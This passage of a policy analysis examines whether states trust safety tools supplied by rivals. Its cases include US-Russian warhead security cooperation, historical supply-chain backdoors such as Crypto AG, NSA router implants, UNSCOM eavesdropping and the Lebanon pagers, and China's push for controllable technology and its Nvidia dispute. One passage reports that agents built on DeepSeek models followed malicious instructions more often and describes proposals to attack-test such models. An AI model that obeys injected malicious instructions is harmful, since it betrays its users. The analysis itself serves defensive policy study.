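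Some accounts treat TOBOS as technology integrated with the warhead, because it tracked the condition of the weapon as well as its surroundings. Sviridov describes it as a monitor for a warhead in its container. If so, TOBOS came much closer to the weapon than a fence does but, unlike a PAL, was not part of the firing circuit. A backdoor in it could have revealed where weapons were or hidden a theft, but could not have stopped a missile from firing. The project is therefore weaker evidence about kill switches than its place in the literature suggests.

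### Negative guidance

American scientists sometimes helped their Russian colleagues through negative guidance, as their predecessors had helped the French. They would say when a Russian proposal would not work, but not what their own laboratory had done instead.

A "no" that rules out half of the remaining possibilities reveals one bit of information, so ten such answers could in principle narrow 1,024 candidate designs down to one. The adviser has to keep track of how much he has revealed, which is difficult in a friendly conversation that goes on for years. The engineer asking for advice also reveals information, because each question shows what he is working on and where he is stuck.

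The method is quite a good defence against sabotage. A dishonest adviser could reject a sound approach or stay silent about a bad one, which might set the Russians back months. But he could not insert a hidden function into equipment that they designed, built and tested themselves. He could steer them towards a design with a weakness that only he knew about, but he would have to do it through yes-or-no answers to experts in the same field.

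The method also depends on the recipient's ability to think of workable designs. Vorontsova said early contacts had shown that neither country had a critical advantage in its designs. American scientists found their Chinese counterparts less prepared for such exchanges. Clyde Layne, who worked on the exchanges at Sandia, recalled that Chinese scientists had confused PALs with a different technique. Misunderstandings like this limit what an adviser can say about a proposal.

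### Trust or poverty?

Ding uses these cases to argue that the more complex a safety tool is, the closer the relationship needed to transfer it. A speech or conference paper can convey a simple tool, so the two countries' engineers hardly need to know each other. If a complex tool has to fit closely with the recipient's weapons, the engineers need trust built through earlier joint work. Ding thinks American and Pakistani engineers lacked that trust. Without it, engineers cannot easily judge mid-conversation which questions are safe to answer.

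The Russian case fits the theory well. The 1988 experiment, the container project and the small contracts of 1993 all came before the formal agreement, and AMIS came before the larger TOBOS project. Paul White of Los Alamos attributed the growth of trust to repeated meetings, and Avrorin valued the 1988 tests most for the trust they created. But Ding found few such ties in China. According to Danny Stillman of Los Alamos, Chinese scientists asked for help with older PALs in the early 1990s, and the United States gave none.

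But Russia in the 1990s was also poor, and more open to foreigners than it had been for decades. Barmakov admitted that his institute's first motives were "curiosity and materialistic interest", and that even modest contracts helped a great deal. Russia was meant to contribute money under the agreement, but Vorontsova said economic conditions did not allow it. Hagengruber estimated that Sandia spent at least 80 per cent of its $1 million account in Russia. On this view, the laboratories accepted American projects because they needed the money, and their government let them because it had few alternatives. The view also holds that the friendships came afterwards and that the participants later gave them too much of the credit.

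The roundtable speakers are not neutral, since they had built the cooperation and mostly remembered it fondly. People who distrusted it are almost absent. Voznyuk insisted that economic need was not the main motive, but a former official would naturally prefer to remember the two sides as equals. None of the speakers describes searching American equipment for hidden devices, but Russian security officers would have done any such search, and none of them spoke at the roundtable.

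Poverty explains why Russia accepted help better than it explains the form of the help. A government that was only short of money might have taken Sandia's finished T-1 instead of developing AMIS. The contracts for developing AMIS did pay Russian salaries, so the laboratories had a financial reason to prefer building their own. But money does not explain why the project left out codes and performance data. China was also poor in those years and asked for help, though the comparison is imperfect because the United States refused.

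Trust alone does not easily explain the later history. By 2003 the scientists had worked together for more than a decade and should have been able to attempt harder projects. But that year, according to Voznyuk, Russian politicians told the laboratories to sign no new contracts. Trust between engineers probably made TOBOS possible, but it could not keep such work going once their governments lost interest. It also mattered, perhaps as much as either trust or money, that Russia's experienced weapons industry could build its own version of almost anything the Americans described.

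### How the cooperation ended

The exchange lapsed in 2005, and participants give several reasons. When the governments renewed it in 2000, they added cooperation on warhead dismantlement in a statement that White called deliberately ambiguous. The laboratories began to study how one country could confirm that the other was destroying its warheads, including with joint US-Russian measuring devices. This work brought in more American laboratories and came closer to Russian secrets. Russian authorities refused to allow joint computer modelling of dismantlement. Several of the Americans later thought that the programme had lost its original focus on safety and security.

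There were legal obstacles too. In 2006 the United States proposed additional documents on liability and intellectual property, and the discussions dragged on without producing a legal basis for new contracts. Hagengruber also said that companies and former officials had hardened the attitude of Russia's security service by trying to profit from the Russians. The Americans had no new projects by 2006 and had ended the remaining work by 2009.

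The larger programme lasted a few years longer. Its agreement expired in 2013, and the narrower replacement did not cover the Russian Defence Ministry, so all joint work on warhead security stopped. Rosatom, the state corporation that had succeeded the atomic energy ministry, then indicated that it did not intend to agree to further projects, and most existing contracts included no work after 2014. The Stanley Foundation brief attributes this to the conflict in Ukraine, wider political differences and Russian resentment of an unequal arrangement, and does not report that anyone had found a backdoor.

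Across these episodes, Moscow readily accepted ideas, even about the inside of a warhead. It also accepted foreign-made equipment that stayed outside the weapon, as long as Russians could examine it, install it and keep the Americans away from most of the sites. It took advice and money for equipment that monitored the warheads themselves, but built that equipment itself. The evidence for this last point comes mostly from TOBOS, and no one is known to have tested it by offering Russia a finished American device for the firing circuit.

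## Have suppliers hidden access or sabotage in products that others trusted?

Nobody has reported finding a backdoor in the equipment that Russia accepted from the United States. But governments have hidden spying devices and explosives in other products that users trusted. The longest-running of these operations used Crypto AG, a Swiss company that made machines for encrypting government messages.

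### Crypto AG

Boris Hagelin, the Swedish inventor who founded Crypto AG, had built a business on Switzerland's reputation for neutrality. According to Gizmodo, the company first made a deal with the CIA in 1951. The CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, became joint owners in June 1970, and the CIA became sole owner in June 1994, according to Crypto Museum, which advised the journalists who exposed the operation.

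The two agencies rigged the machines so that they could easily read the customers' messages. The company sold to some 120 countries, and roughly 40 per cent of the foreign communications that American codebreakers processed in the 1980s came from its machines, according to press reports summarised by Daily Sabah (2020). One customer was Pakistan, which was later wary of American technology near its warheads.

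The secret ownership of Crypto AG became public in February 2020, when Miller (2020) published the findings of a joint investigation by the Washington Post and German and Swiss broadcasters in *'The intelligence coup of the century'*. The journalists relied on an internal CIA history from 2004 and a German oral history from 2008, and did not say how they had obtained them. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry then officially confirmed the secret. It found that Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known of the ownership since 1993 and had used the knowledge to decrypt foreign messages without telling the responsible minister, according to *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020). The Swiss government learned of the arrangement only in late 2019 (The Local, 2020).

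Some customers had become suspicious much earlier. Iran arrested a Crypto salesman in 1992 and held him for about nine months. The BND left the operation in the early 1990s because it feared exposure, but the CIA continued until it sold the company's assets in 2018, according to The Daily Beast. The operation had therefore ended before the story broke. Much of the embarrassment fell on Switzerland, where an international lawyer quoted by Swissinfo called the affair a clear violation of neutrality.

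Even most of the company's employees apparently did not know who owned it. Neither the Soviet Union nor China was a customer. The operation worked on governments that believed they were buying from a neutral company. A rival that openly offers a safety tool would not have that advantage.

### Equipment intercepted in transit

Someone can also add a backdoor to an honest manufacturer's product before it reaches the customer. In a June 2010 newsletter, a manager at the US National Security Agency (NSA) described how its staff intercepted routers and servers on their way to foreign customers, added surveillance implants, resealed the boxes and sent them on. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked the document. Engadget's *Latest Snowden leak reveals the NSA intercepted and bugged Cisco routers* (2014) reports that the journalist Glenn Greenwald published it in May 2014 with a photograph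 of staff at work on a Cisco router.

The NSA's practice of intercepting and altering network devices is well documented because the agency described it itself. Greenwald, quoted in Network Computing's *NSA Allegedly Installs Backdoors On US Network Devices* (2014), wrote that the agency did this "routinely", but nobody outside it knows how many devices it altered or for how many years. *Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception* (Schneier, 2015) quotes a description of an implant that first contacted the NSA several months after the interception. A customer who monitored the new router for only the first few weeks would have seen no suspicious traffic.

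Cisco suffered more visible harm than the NSA did. Its chief executive complained to President Obama, and the company began sending some shipments to decoy addresses. In its *Customer Recommendations*, Cisco denied working with any government to weaken its products. The leaks also strengthened the argument in China for replacing American technology.

### The UN inspectors in Iraq

The closest parallel to a backdoor in an assurance tool comes from Iraq, where an inspection system was used for espionage. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council set up a Special Commission (UNSCOM) to verify that Iraq had destroyed its missiles and its chemical and biological weapons. UNSCOM borrowed most of its experts and much of its equipment from governments. UNSCOM's American deputy chairman recalled in the Yale-UN Oral History Project's *Interview with Charles Duelfer* (2000) that the first staff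 did not even have maps.

In 1999 the American press described two eavesdropping operations that used UNSCOM as cover. One used radio scanners, and UNSCOM's leaders had approved it. The other allegedly used antennas hidden in the inspectors' camera network, and the leaders said they had known nothing about it.

Iraqi security units were warning weapons sites by radio that UN inspectors were coming and telling them what to hide. In 1995 Scott Ritter, an American inspector, asked Israeli intelligence for commercial scanners that could record these messages, and UNSCOM's Swedish chairman, Rolf Ekeus, approved their use the next year. Inspectors carried the scanners around Iraq and sent the recordings to Britain, Israel and the United States for decoding, according to a Washington Post article of 8 January 1999 reproduced in Klevnas's *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?*.

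The same units guarded Saddam Hussein, so the recordings also revealed how he protected himself. UNSCOM soon lost control of what it had collected. In September 1996 Ekeus complained to the director of the CIA that UNSCOM had carried out three such missions and received none of the data, according to a memo quoted by Gellman (1999).

In March 1998 the United States took over the collection. American military intelligence agents entered Iraq as UNSCOM staff and installed automatic listening devices disguised as harmless objects, according to TIME. The devices sent what they picked up to the NSA by satellite. The NSA shared the relevant parts with only two people at UNSCOM: Duelfer and Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who had succeeded Ekeus. UNSCOM could not tell whether it was getting everything relevant. When its officials grew suspicious, the Americans arranged for them to visit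 NSA headquarters and see the raw material. The recipient of an assurance tool that reported to its supplier first would have much the same difficulty knowing whether it was getting everything relevant.

The Washington Post and the Boston Globe exposed the scanning operation on 6 January 1999, drawing on sources close to the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan. Butler's first response, quoted in RFE/RL's *Iraq* (1999), was "Are we spies? Absolutely not!" *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reports that American officials at first denied any joint effort to penetrate Saddam's security units and described the intelligence they had received as a by-product of inspection. They confirmed the monitoring within a day or so.

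The Security Council had sent UNSCOM's inspectors to find what Iraq was hiding, so a White House aide had a point when he told TIME that "the whole purpose of UNSCOM was to spy on Iraq". But the Council had not authorised the inspectors to collect military intelligence for one of its members. According to press reports summarised by the Arms Control Association, that intelligence helped Washington choose targets for its air strikes on Iraq in December 1998.

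### The hidden antennas

A more serious allegation, about the camera network, came two months later. UNSCOM's remote monitoring system covered more than 300 Iraqi sites. For its first three years, inspectors drove out to collect the videotapes. From March 1996, with Iraq's consent, a chain of radio relays sent the pictures to Baghdad. On 2 March 1999, Gellman (1999) reported that the American technicians who built the relays were intelligence operatives and had hidden antennas in the structures, some of them near important junctions in the Iraqi army's microwave network. The antennas picked up ordinary military messages, which UNSCOM had no use for.

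Iraq limited what the inspectors' declared cameras could record. Duelfer remembered that in 1994, when inspectors wanted to watch a distant gate through a telephoto lens, the Iraqis objected that the camera would see outside the facility and offered to move the wall and the gate closer to it. Such limits could not have stopped an undeclared sensor in a hilltop relay.

According to Gellman's sources, American officials wanted a channel that did not depend on a multinational body. They accepted the risk of discrediting international arms inspections, partly because they thought discovery was unlikely. They told neither Ekeus nor Butler. The sources said the CIA did inform Duelfer, who did not return Gellman's calls.

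The evidence for the antennas is weaker than for the scanners because it comes from anonymous officials and unpublished documents. Ekeus thought the story could not be true, since the relays stood in the open and Iraqi counterintelligence was "dismantling these stations all the time". His objection is substantial, although an extra antenna may be hard to recognise in equipment full of radio parts.

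Gellman also reported that an Iranian agent had noticed encrypted transmissions in Baghdad and suspected an American listening operation. Britain intercepted the agent's message and asked the NSA about it in May 1997. The agent may have picked up the encrypted telephones that, according to Duelfer, UNSCOM used between Baghdad, Bahrain and New York. The scanning operation does not explain the transmissions, because inspectors were still sending its recordings out by hand.

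The official response makes the story more credible without proving it. In January a senior American official had told reporters that the United States did not put its own agents on UN teams. In March, spokesmen for the CIA, the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department all declined to repeat a categorical denial. The White House spokesman said that everything the United States had done was to support UNSCOM, but would not say whether UNSCOM had known about it, according to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*

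UNSCOM had already withdrawn in December 1998, just before the air strikes, and Iraq refused to let it return, so neither disclosure ended the inspections. But the scandal made the commission harder to revive. The Security Council replaced it in December 1999, and inspectors went back only in November 2002, according to UNA-UK. Espionage does not explain the whole gap, because France, Russia and China already wanted a less confrontational inspectorate. Ekeus later blamed Britain for UNSCOM's dissolution, in evidence quoted in the Iraq Inquiry's *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*.

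According to Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, Annan, Butler and Ekeus all worried that the charges would make future arms agreements harder to verify. The damage to Washington's reputation seems to have faded faster. FAIR, an American media-watch group, found that by September 2002 the Post and the Globe were presenting the spying as an Iraqi accusation, although their own reporters had exposed it.

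In March 1999, a UN panel recommended that the UN employ more of the inspectors directly, set specifications for all monitoring equipment and buy new technology independently (Amorim, 1999, *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the panels established*). It also wanted a "one-way only" relationship with intelligence agencies, which could give information to the inspectors but get none back.

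Duelfer doubted that direct employment would help much. UNSCOM could send a borrowed expert home within two days, but the UN found it very hard to dismiss its own staff. He was also certain that Iraq had paid at least one UN employee for information. He admitted that a good deal of what UNSCOM learned had gone back to governments through their nationals on its staff.

The Iraqi case differs from an offered safety tool because the Security Council had imposed the inspections on a defeated country. A State Department spokesman argued this at the time, saying that other arms control arrangements are voluntary and that Iraq set no precedent. A state that is free to refuse can demand a closer look at the equipment. But if the antennas existed, Iraq failed to find them even though it had the relays on its own territory and, according to Ekeus, regularly took them apart.

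### The pagers in Lebanon

On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers used by Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, exploded at almost the same moment. Hand-held radios exploded the next day. The attacks killed dozens of people, including children, and wounded more than 3,000. Israeli intelligence had arranged for explosives to be placed in the devices before Hezbollah bought them through intermediaries. Hezbollah had chosen pagers because it feared that Israel could track mobile phones.

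The explosions are not disputed, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu acknowledged in November 2024 that he had approved the pager operation. Much of the detail comes from unnamed officials and from former Israeli agents who have a motive to embellish. Hezbollah had used the pagers for months before they exploded. According to the former agents, it had bought the radios about ten years earlier and never discovered the explosives inside.

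The attack exposed the method, so Israel could hardly expect it to work on Hezbollah again. It also did commercial damage to the Taiwanese company whose brand the pagers carried. The company said a Hungarian firm had made them under licence, and prosecutors in Taiwan questioned its head. Of these cases, this one most resembles a kill switch, because the devices worked normally until a signal set them off. But Hezbollah did not know it was buying from Israel, and it would never have accepted a pager that Israel openly offered.

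### The disputed Soviet pipeline

Thomas Reed, who had worked on the US National Security Council, told the most famous story of sabotaged software in his 2004 memoir, *At the Abyss*. He wrote that the CIA had let Soviet agents steal control software with a hidden fault, which later caused a huge explosion on a Siberian gas pipeline in 1982.

Part of the background is better supported. A KGB officer had given French intelligence a list of the Western technology that Moscow was trying to obtain. Gus Weiss, another official at the National Security Council, wrote in a CIA journal in 1996 that the United States had used this information to pass defective goods to the Soviet Union. He mentioned flawed turbines on a gas pipeline, but not sabotaged software or an explosion. A former KGB official from the region remembered a pipeline explosion that year but blamed bad construction. Sceptics also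 doubt that Soviet pipelines depended on software enough for such a fault to matter. No published document confirms the explosion, so Reed's account is an unproven claim by one well-placed man.

Even if he was right, Soviet agents stole the software, so they could not ask for the specification or send engineers to watch the tests. The story is therefore weak evidence about a tool that a recipient is free to examine before accepting it.

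### Why these cases do not give a rate

It is tempting to use this record to estimate the probability that an offered tool contains a backdoor. To do that, one would need to know how many products states have supplied to others and how many of those had backdoors, and neither number is available. Let k be the number of known cases, f the share of all backdoors that ever become public, and N the number of products supplied. The rate is then

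k / (fN).

Counting Crypto AG, the intercepted equipment, the Iraqi inspections and the pagers gives k = 4. If half of all backdoors become public and states have supplied 1,000 comparable products, the rate is 0.8 per cent. If only a tenth become public and states have supplied 100 such products, it is 40 per cent. Both pairs of assumptions are invented, and nothing in the record favours either.

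Even k is uncertain. Crypto AG could count as one case or as 120, one for each customer country. The list also leaves out suspected backdoors, such as the one in Dual EC, an American standard for generating random numbers. Clean products are hard to count too, because nobody writes exposés about them. The blankets and plutonium containers that Russia received were probably clean, but they are on record only because the people who worked on them later told their stories.

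The cases show that some states have hidden access or sabotage in products that others trusted. They are weaker evidence about safety tools, because only the Iraqi case involved an inspection system, and the aim there was to eavesdrop on Iraq. Nobody is reported to have falsified the inspectors' results or used their equipment to interfere with an Iraqi weapon. There is no well-documented public case of a kill switch or trojan in a nuclear lock or a program for testing weapons. That is only mildly reassuring, because states have very rarely supplied such tools to a rival.

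The public learned of these backdoors through leaks by officials and a contractor, through journalists' reports, and, in Lebanon, when the devices exploded. None of the four first became public because the recipient's engineers had found it. This may make recipients look worse at searching than they are, because a state that finds a backdoor has good reason to keep the discovery secret and feed the supplier false information.

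## Why does China want technology it can control itself?

Chinese weapon scientists asked the United States for help with permissive action links (PALs) at least twice, around 1982 and in the early 1990s, and the Americans refused both times. The earlier request, which is less well known, went through Harold Agnew, a former Los Alamos director who wanted every nuclear power to have PALs. When he toured China's test site at Lop Nur as a private citizen, his hosts gave him a request for the technology to take back to Washington. According to Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Department of Energy officials answered that the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. Siegfried Hecker directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997 and knew many of the people involved.

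The legal objection was weaker for China than it would later be for Pakistan, because China had tested a bomb in 1964, early enough to count as a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty. By the early 1990s, American officials had a more practical reason to refuse. They feared that explaining the locks would teach China too much about American weapons, perhaps including how to defeat their locks.

China seems to have needed help with warhead safety. In a 1994 paper for the Department of Energy, Hecker and his colleagues concluded that Chinese designers had concentrated on making warheads reliable and relied mostly on careful handling for safety. The warheads apparently lacked one-point safety, a design property that prevents an accidental detonation of the explosive at any single point from producing a significant nuclear yield. They also suggested that China might already have received help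 with PALs from Russia. If so, the American refusal to help had only led China to another supplier.

That October, Hecker visited the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's warheads, and his hosts were particularly interested in collaborating on weapon safety and security. The State Department restricted the new exchange programme to nonproliferation and the protection of nuclear material, and officials from six agencies supervised it. Hecker recalls that most of Washington was worried about Chinese espionage and China's possible links to the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea.

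Ding therefore treats China in the 1990s as a case in which the United States withheld help. Chinese officials may also have been reluctant to put an American device in a warhead, but they never had to decide. They had asked for help with a technology, not a finished lock, and there is no known record of anyone offering them one.

### What each side wanted from the exchanges

The Chinese hosts had good reason to suspect their American visitors. Wu Riqiang, a Chinese arms control specialist, wrote in a Carnegie volume on Chinese nuclear thinking that China knew the exchanges served American intelligence. American accounts support him. Five Americans toured Lop Nur in June 1990, and according to Hecker, the Chinese knew that three of them were associated with foreign intelligence analysis. Coll (2001) reported in the Washington Post article *The Man Inside China's Bomb Labs* that one of the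 three, Danny Stillman, made nine trips to China between 1990 and 1999 and collected the names of more than 2,000 scientists at its nuclear weapons facilities.

Some of what the visitors learned had direct military value. The strength of the seismic waves from an underground explosion depends partly on the surrounding rock, so knowing the rock helps analysts estimate the bomb's yield more accurately. Agnew had taken home pieces of drilled rock from Lop Nur for Los Alamos to analyse. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) writes that the United States later used information about the geology and depth of the test tunnels to estimate Chinese yields more precisely.

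China let the visitors in anyway. Hecker thinks its scientists wanted to learn how American laboratories recruited people, organised research and kept good scientists interested, which would be useful for much longer than any particular secret. His explanation fits the range of subjects they asked about, but he championed the exchanges and has reason to describe both sides' motives generously. The Chinese apparently accepted some spying by the visitors in exchange for their knowledge. Hosts can choose what a visitor sees, and the visitor leaves after a week, but a device inside a warhead would have been much harder to supervise.

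American suspicion ended the laboratory programme. In 1999 a House of Representatives committee led by Christopher Cox accused China of stealing the designs of advanced American warheads. According to *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023), the committee also alleged that China had used the laboratory exchanges to gather intelligence. A separate panel under Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that China had obtained classified warhead information by espionage, but thought Chinese designers had more likely used it to inform their own work than to copy American warheads. The panel also advised against abandoning scientific contacts.

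China then broke off contact with the American weapons laboratories. When both sides explored resuming contact in the mid-2000s, the Chinese general in charge of weapons research wanted a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Hecker says American officials would accept "legal" but not "beneficial". The Cox report had led many Chinese to believe that their celebrated weapon scientists had succeeded by stealing, so the wording mattered to the general personally. Nobody is reported to have found a backdoor in anything the Americans brought.

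Later cooperation involved almost no equipment. From 2014 to 2020, Stanford University and Chinese nuclear institutes studied ways to analyse threats such as radioactive "dirty bombs", often by working through invented scenarios. Brandt and Hecker explain that the organisers focused on defining threats and requirements because China could by then build any security systems it considered essential.

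### The meaning of "secure and controllable"

China preferred to have its own technology long before it worried about computers. In the 1950s the Soviet Union promised to help it build an atomic bomb, but withdrew the help when the two governments fell out, and China finished the work alone. A state with that history would want to know whether a foreign supplier can cut it off, as well as whether the supplier can spy on it or sabotage it.

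Chinese policy covers both worries with the phrase "secure and controllable" (*anquan kekong*). The phrase was in use before 2013, but its meaning is clearest in the rules for reviewing network products that took effect in June 2017. Reviewers must consider whether an outsider could illegally control, disturb or interrupt a product (the kill switch), and whether the supplier could use it to collect information about its users (spying). The rules also cover weaknesses in the supply chain and the danger that a supplier will exploit its customers' dependence. Dependence is a separate risk because a supplier can leave users helpless by withholding updates or spare parts, even if the product has no hidden function.

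Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013 made this more urgent. Chinese state media called eight American companies, including Cisco, Microsoft and Intel, a danger to the country. In February 2014 Xi Jinping said that there could be no national security without cybersecurity. Three months later the central government's purchasing office excluded Windows 8 from new computers. In August it extended the restrictions beyond American companies, removing both Symantec and Russia's Kaspersky from its list of approved antivirus suppliers.

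In September 2014 China's banking regulator and three other agencies told banks to increase their use of secure and controllable technology by at least 15 per cent a year from 2015, until it made up at least 75 per cent of the total in 2019. More detailed rules issued in December required suppliers to file their source code with the regulator and, according to the New York Times, to build in ports through which Chinese officials could monitor data. Such ports would have been close to backdoors themselves, although the policy began with fear of foreign backdoors. American and European companies and governments protested, and the regulator suspended the December rules in April 2015.

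The principle remained in legislation. The National Security Law of July 2015 calls for core network technology and the information systems of important sectors to be secure and controllable. The Cybersecurity Law, passed in November 2016 and in effect from June 2017, uses the milder phrase "secure and trustworthy". It also requires operators of critical infrastructure to undergo a security review when they buy products that may affect national security. In May 2023 the American memory-chip maker Micron failed such a review, and the authorities told those operators to stop buying its products. The authorities said they had found serious security problems but published no technical details.

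### How far has replacement gone?

In December 2019 the Financial Times reported an order for Chinese government offices to replace foreign computers and software within three years. They were to complete 30 per cent of the replacement in 2020, 50 per cent in 2021 and the last 20 per cent in 2022. Brokers estimated that 20 to 30 million pieces of hardware would need replacing.

The work was unfinished when the deadline passed, and later orders widened the campaign. According to the Wall Street Journal, a September 2022 order known as Document 79 told state-owned companies to replace foreign software by 2027 and report their progress every quarter. The order covers ordinary office programs as well as sensitive systems. In December 2023 the authorities published a list of 18 approved processors for government computers. All were Chinese designs, although some used foreign instruction sets,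 the basic commands that a processor understands.

Much less is known about what offices actually use than about the targets. Reuters found that Cisco had 60 products on the central government's purchasing list in 2012 and none by late 2014. But the list covered only one purchasing channel, and equipment that was already installed could stay in use for years. Microsoft's president told Congress in 2024 that China provided only about 1.5 per cent of the company's revenue. That figure is a poor measure of how many Chinese offices still run Windows, because China has long used a great deal of unlicensed software. Replacement has probably gone furthest in new desktop computers bought for central government, and been slower in specialised software and advanced AI chips, where Chinese alternatives have been weaker.

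China is less dependent on foreign AI models. Local governments were already deploying models from the Chinese company DeepSeek by March 2025, according to Cheung, McReynolds and colleagues (2025), in *China Brief*. Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, counts seven leading Chinese developers and notes that Zhipu's GLM-5, a large model released in February 2026, is compatible with chips from the Chinese company Huawei. The state also controls domestic models closely. Developers must pass a security assessment before releasing a model to the public, and rules from 2023 give officials access to its training data and parameters. So Chinese officials consider a model controllable when the state can examine it and decide how people use it, not merely when a Chinese company makes it.

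### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned the American chip company Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in its H20 chip. Nvidia had designed the H20 for the Chinese market, with less computing power than its best chips to comply with American export rules. The US government had blocked sales of the H20 to China in April and agreed to allow them again two weeks before the summons. Nvidia replied that its chips contain no backdoors that would let anyone control them remotely. In a longer statement on 5 August, its chief security officer argued that hackers could exploit a built-in kill switch.

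The regulator pointed to American proposals for tracking chips. Senator Tom Cotton had introduced the Chip Security Act in May to stop smugglers from taking advanced chips to China. The bill would require exported chips to have a way to verify their location within six months of its enactment.

Such a check can work by timing. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply takes a time t, the distance d between server and chip satisfies

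d ≤ ct/2,

where c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of it and cannot be in Beijing. Delays in the network can make the chip look farther away than it is, but never nearer. The owner would know about the check and could see the messages, and a check of this kind gives nobody the power to stop the chip.

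Some American proposals went further. Representative Bill Foster told Reuters in May 2025 that he also wanted to prevent chips from starting without the proper licence. A Chinese buyer would have good reason to call that a kill switch, even if the law described it openly.

The proposals show that influential Americans wanted control over chips after export, and a Chinese official could reasonably wonder whether an intelligence service had already secretly arranged it. None of this shows that the H20 had a hidden function. Congress had not passed the bills, and lawmakers would have had less reason to demand location reporting if Nvidia's chips already did it. The regulator published no test results with the summons.

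Beijing's next steps are hard to explain as a response to a fault in one chip. In September 2025, according to the Financial Times, the regulator told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China, the RTX Pro 6000D. Reuters reported in November that new state-funded data centres had to use domestic AI chips. In December President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the much more powerful H200. Chinese customs officers at first held it back, but by late January 2026, according to Reuters, Beijing had approved a first batch for large technology companies.

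Security software may be more closely comparable to an assurance tool. In January 2026 Reuters reported that the authorities had told Chinese companies to stop using products from about a dozen American and Israeli firms, including Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet and Check Point. Officials reportedly feared that the software could collect confidential information and send it abroad. A program that protects a network has to monitor most of what happens on it, and many such programs routinely send reports to their maker. If the customer had agreed to these reports, the maker could use them to spy without adding a hidden function.

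### Security, industry or bargaining?

Three motives could explain this record. Chinese officials may really fear backdoors and cut-offs, want to build up domestic companies, or want something to trade in negotiations with Washington. These motives can easily coincide, because an official who bans foreign chips out of fear also creates demand for Chinese ones.

If China's rules come from real fear about security, they should be strictest for the most sensitive systems, wherever the supplier comes from. The removal of a Russian antivirus company in 2014 fits this well, as does a policy that keeps foreign chips out of state-funded data centres while allowing private companies to buy some. Fear is a weaker explanation for why the bank rules set a percentage, because a bank that has replaced 75 per cent of its technology may still have a dangerous product in the remaining 25 per cent.

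The percentage makes more sense as industrial policy, since it guarantees Chinese companies a growing market. Document 79 also covers ordinary office software, which suggests the same motive. If industrial policy is the main motive, bans should come only when a Chinese substitute is good enough. The approval of the H200 fits this pattern, because Chinese companies could not yet make an equally capable chip in large numbers. According to the Quincy Institute, China now values scientific cooperation mainly for how it serves national goals, including domestic capabilities, whereas in the late twentieth century it often treated integration into world science as a goal in itself.

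If China were using its security fears to bargain, the timing of its complaints would show it. The H20 summons came two weeks after an American concession, when a complaint could make that concession worth less. The suspension of the bank rules in 2015 shows that foreign pressure could change Chinese policy. But a government can also give way on a sincere fear if holding out would do too much harm, so a reversal alone does not show that the fear was a pretence.

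Better evidence would come from cases in which each motive would lead to a different decision. Suppose a foreign company offers a product that has no Chinese equivalent, allows full inspection and agrees to support it for decades. If officials refuse it for a military network but buy it for an ordinary factory, they are most likely worried about security. If they accept it for both and ban it as soon as a Chinese company can make one, industrial policy is the more likely reason. If they lift the ban when the United States relaxes an unrelated tariff, they were probably bargaining. Internal test reports would be even better evidence, especially if they showed that officials had searched for a backdoor before accusing a supplier, but China is unlikely to publish them.

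Judging by the public record, security fears and industrial policy together explain China's long campaign quite well, while bargaining seems to matter more for the timing of particular disputes. The fears are probably strongest in the armed forces, whose purchases outsiders know least about.

### American suspicion of Chinese models

American analysts reason about Chinese AI models in much the same way. Remler, a former State Department adviser at the Center for a New American Security in Washington, argues that the biggest risks come from the political system that produces the models. He cites a 2017 Chinese law that requires all organisations and citizens to help with state intelligence work, and concludes that any Chinese company can become an instrument of the state. A Chinese analyst could use Snowden's documents to make a similar argument about American companies.

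The technical evidence he gives is mostly about security weaknesses. Agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than their American counterparts to follow malicious instructions. That is a good reason to keep them away from sensitive work, but a careless developer could produce the same result without any order from Beijing. People who already distrust the developer will tend to think the flaw is deliberate, even though it may only be poor engineering.

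Remler's proposals rely heavily on testing. He wants the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment of each advanced Chinese model within 72 hours of its release, and the Department of Energy to run a classified programme that attacks the models to find their faults. By his count, the Commerce Department had published only three assessments by June 2026, all weeks or months late. Chinese developers make testing easier by releasing many models with open weights, so an American laboratory can download one and run it on a computer with no outside connection.

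### What would China do with a foreign assurance tool?

No public Chinese decision on a foreign AI assurance tool for weapons is known, so the evidence has to come from other products. The civilian rules are an uncertain guide to military choices, and the requests for PALs came when China was well behind the United States in nuclear technology. Chinese scientists might be more willing to accept a foreign tool in a field where they felt similarly far behind.

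A finished American testing program for drones would have most of the features that have worried Chinese officials elsewhere. Like foreign security software, it would need access to the inner workings of the system it protects and would depend on its maker for updates. Using a trained model to judge whether a weapon behaved acceptably could raise another objection. Remler reports that Chinese military commentators argued in 2023 that Western AI systems reflect Western political values and could subtly influence their users. A Chinese commander might not want an American model to decide what behavior is acceptable.

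The nuclear exchanges suggest that China would be more interested in the methods behind the program than in the program itself, especially if Chinese engineers could apply them without describing their drones to anyone. Some current proposals would involve sharing only methods. APLN's *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* favours keeping fail-safes on nuclear weapons and suggests that China and the United States jointly provide training and technical support to other nuclear powers to prevent AI from causing a nuclear crisis. The two countries would first have to agree on what to teach, but neither would have to install the other's software.

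## What could be hidden in AI assurance software, and could the recipient find it?

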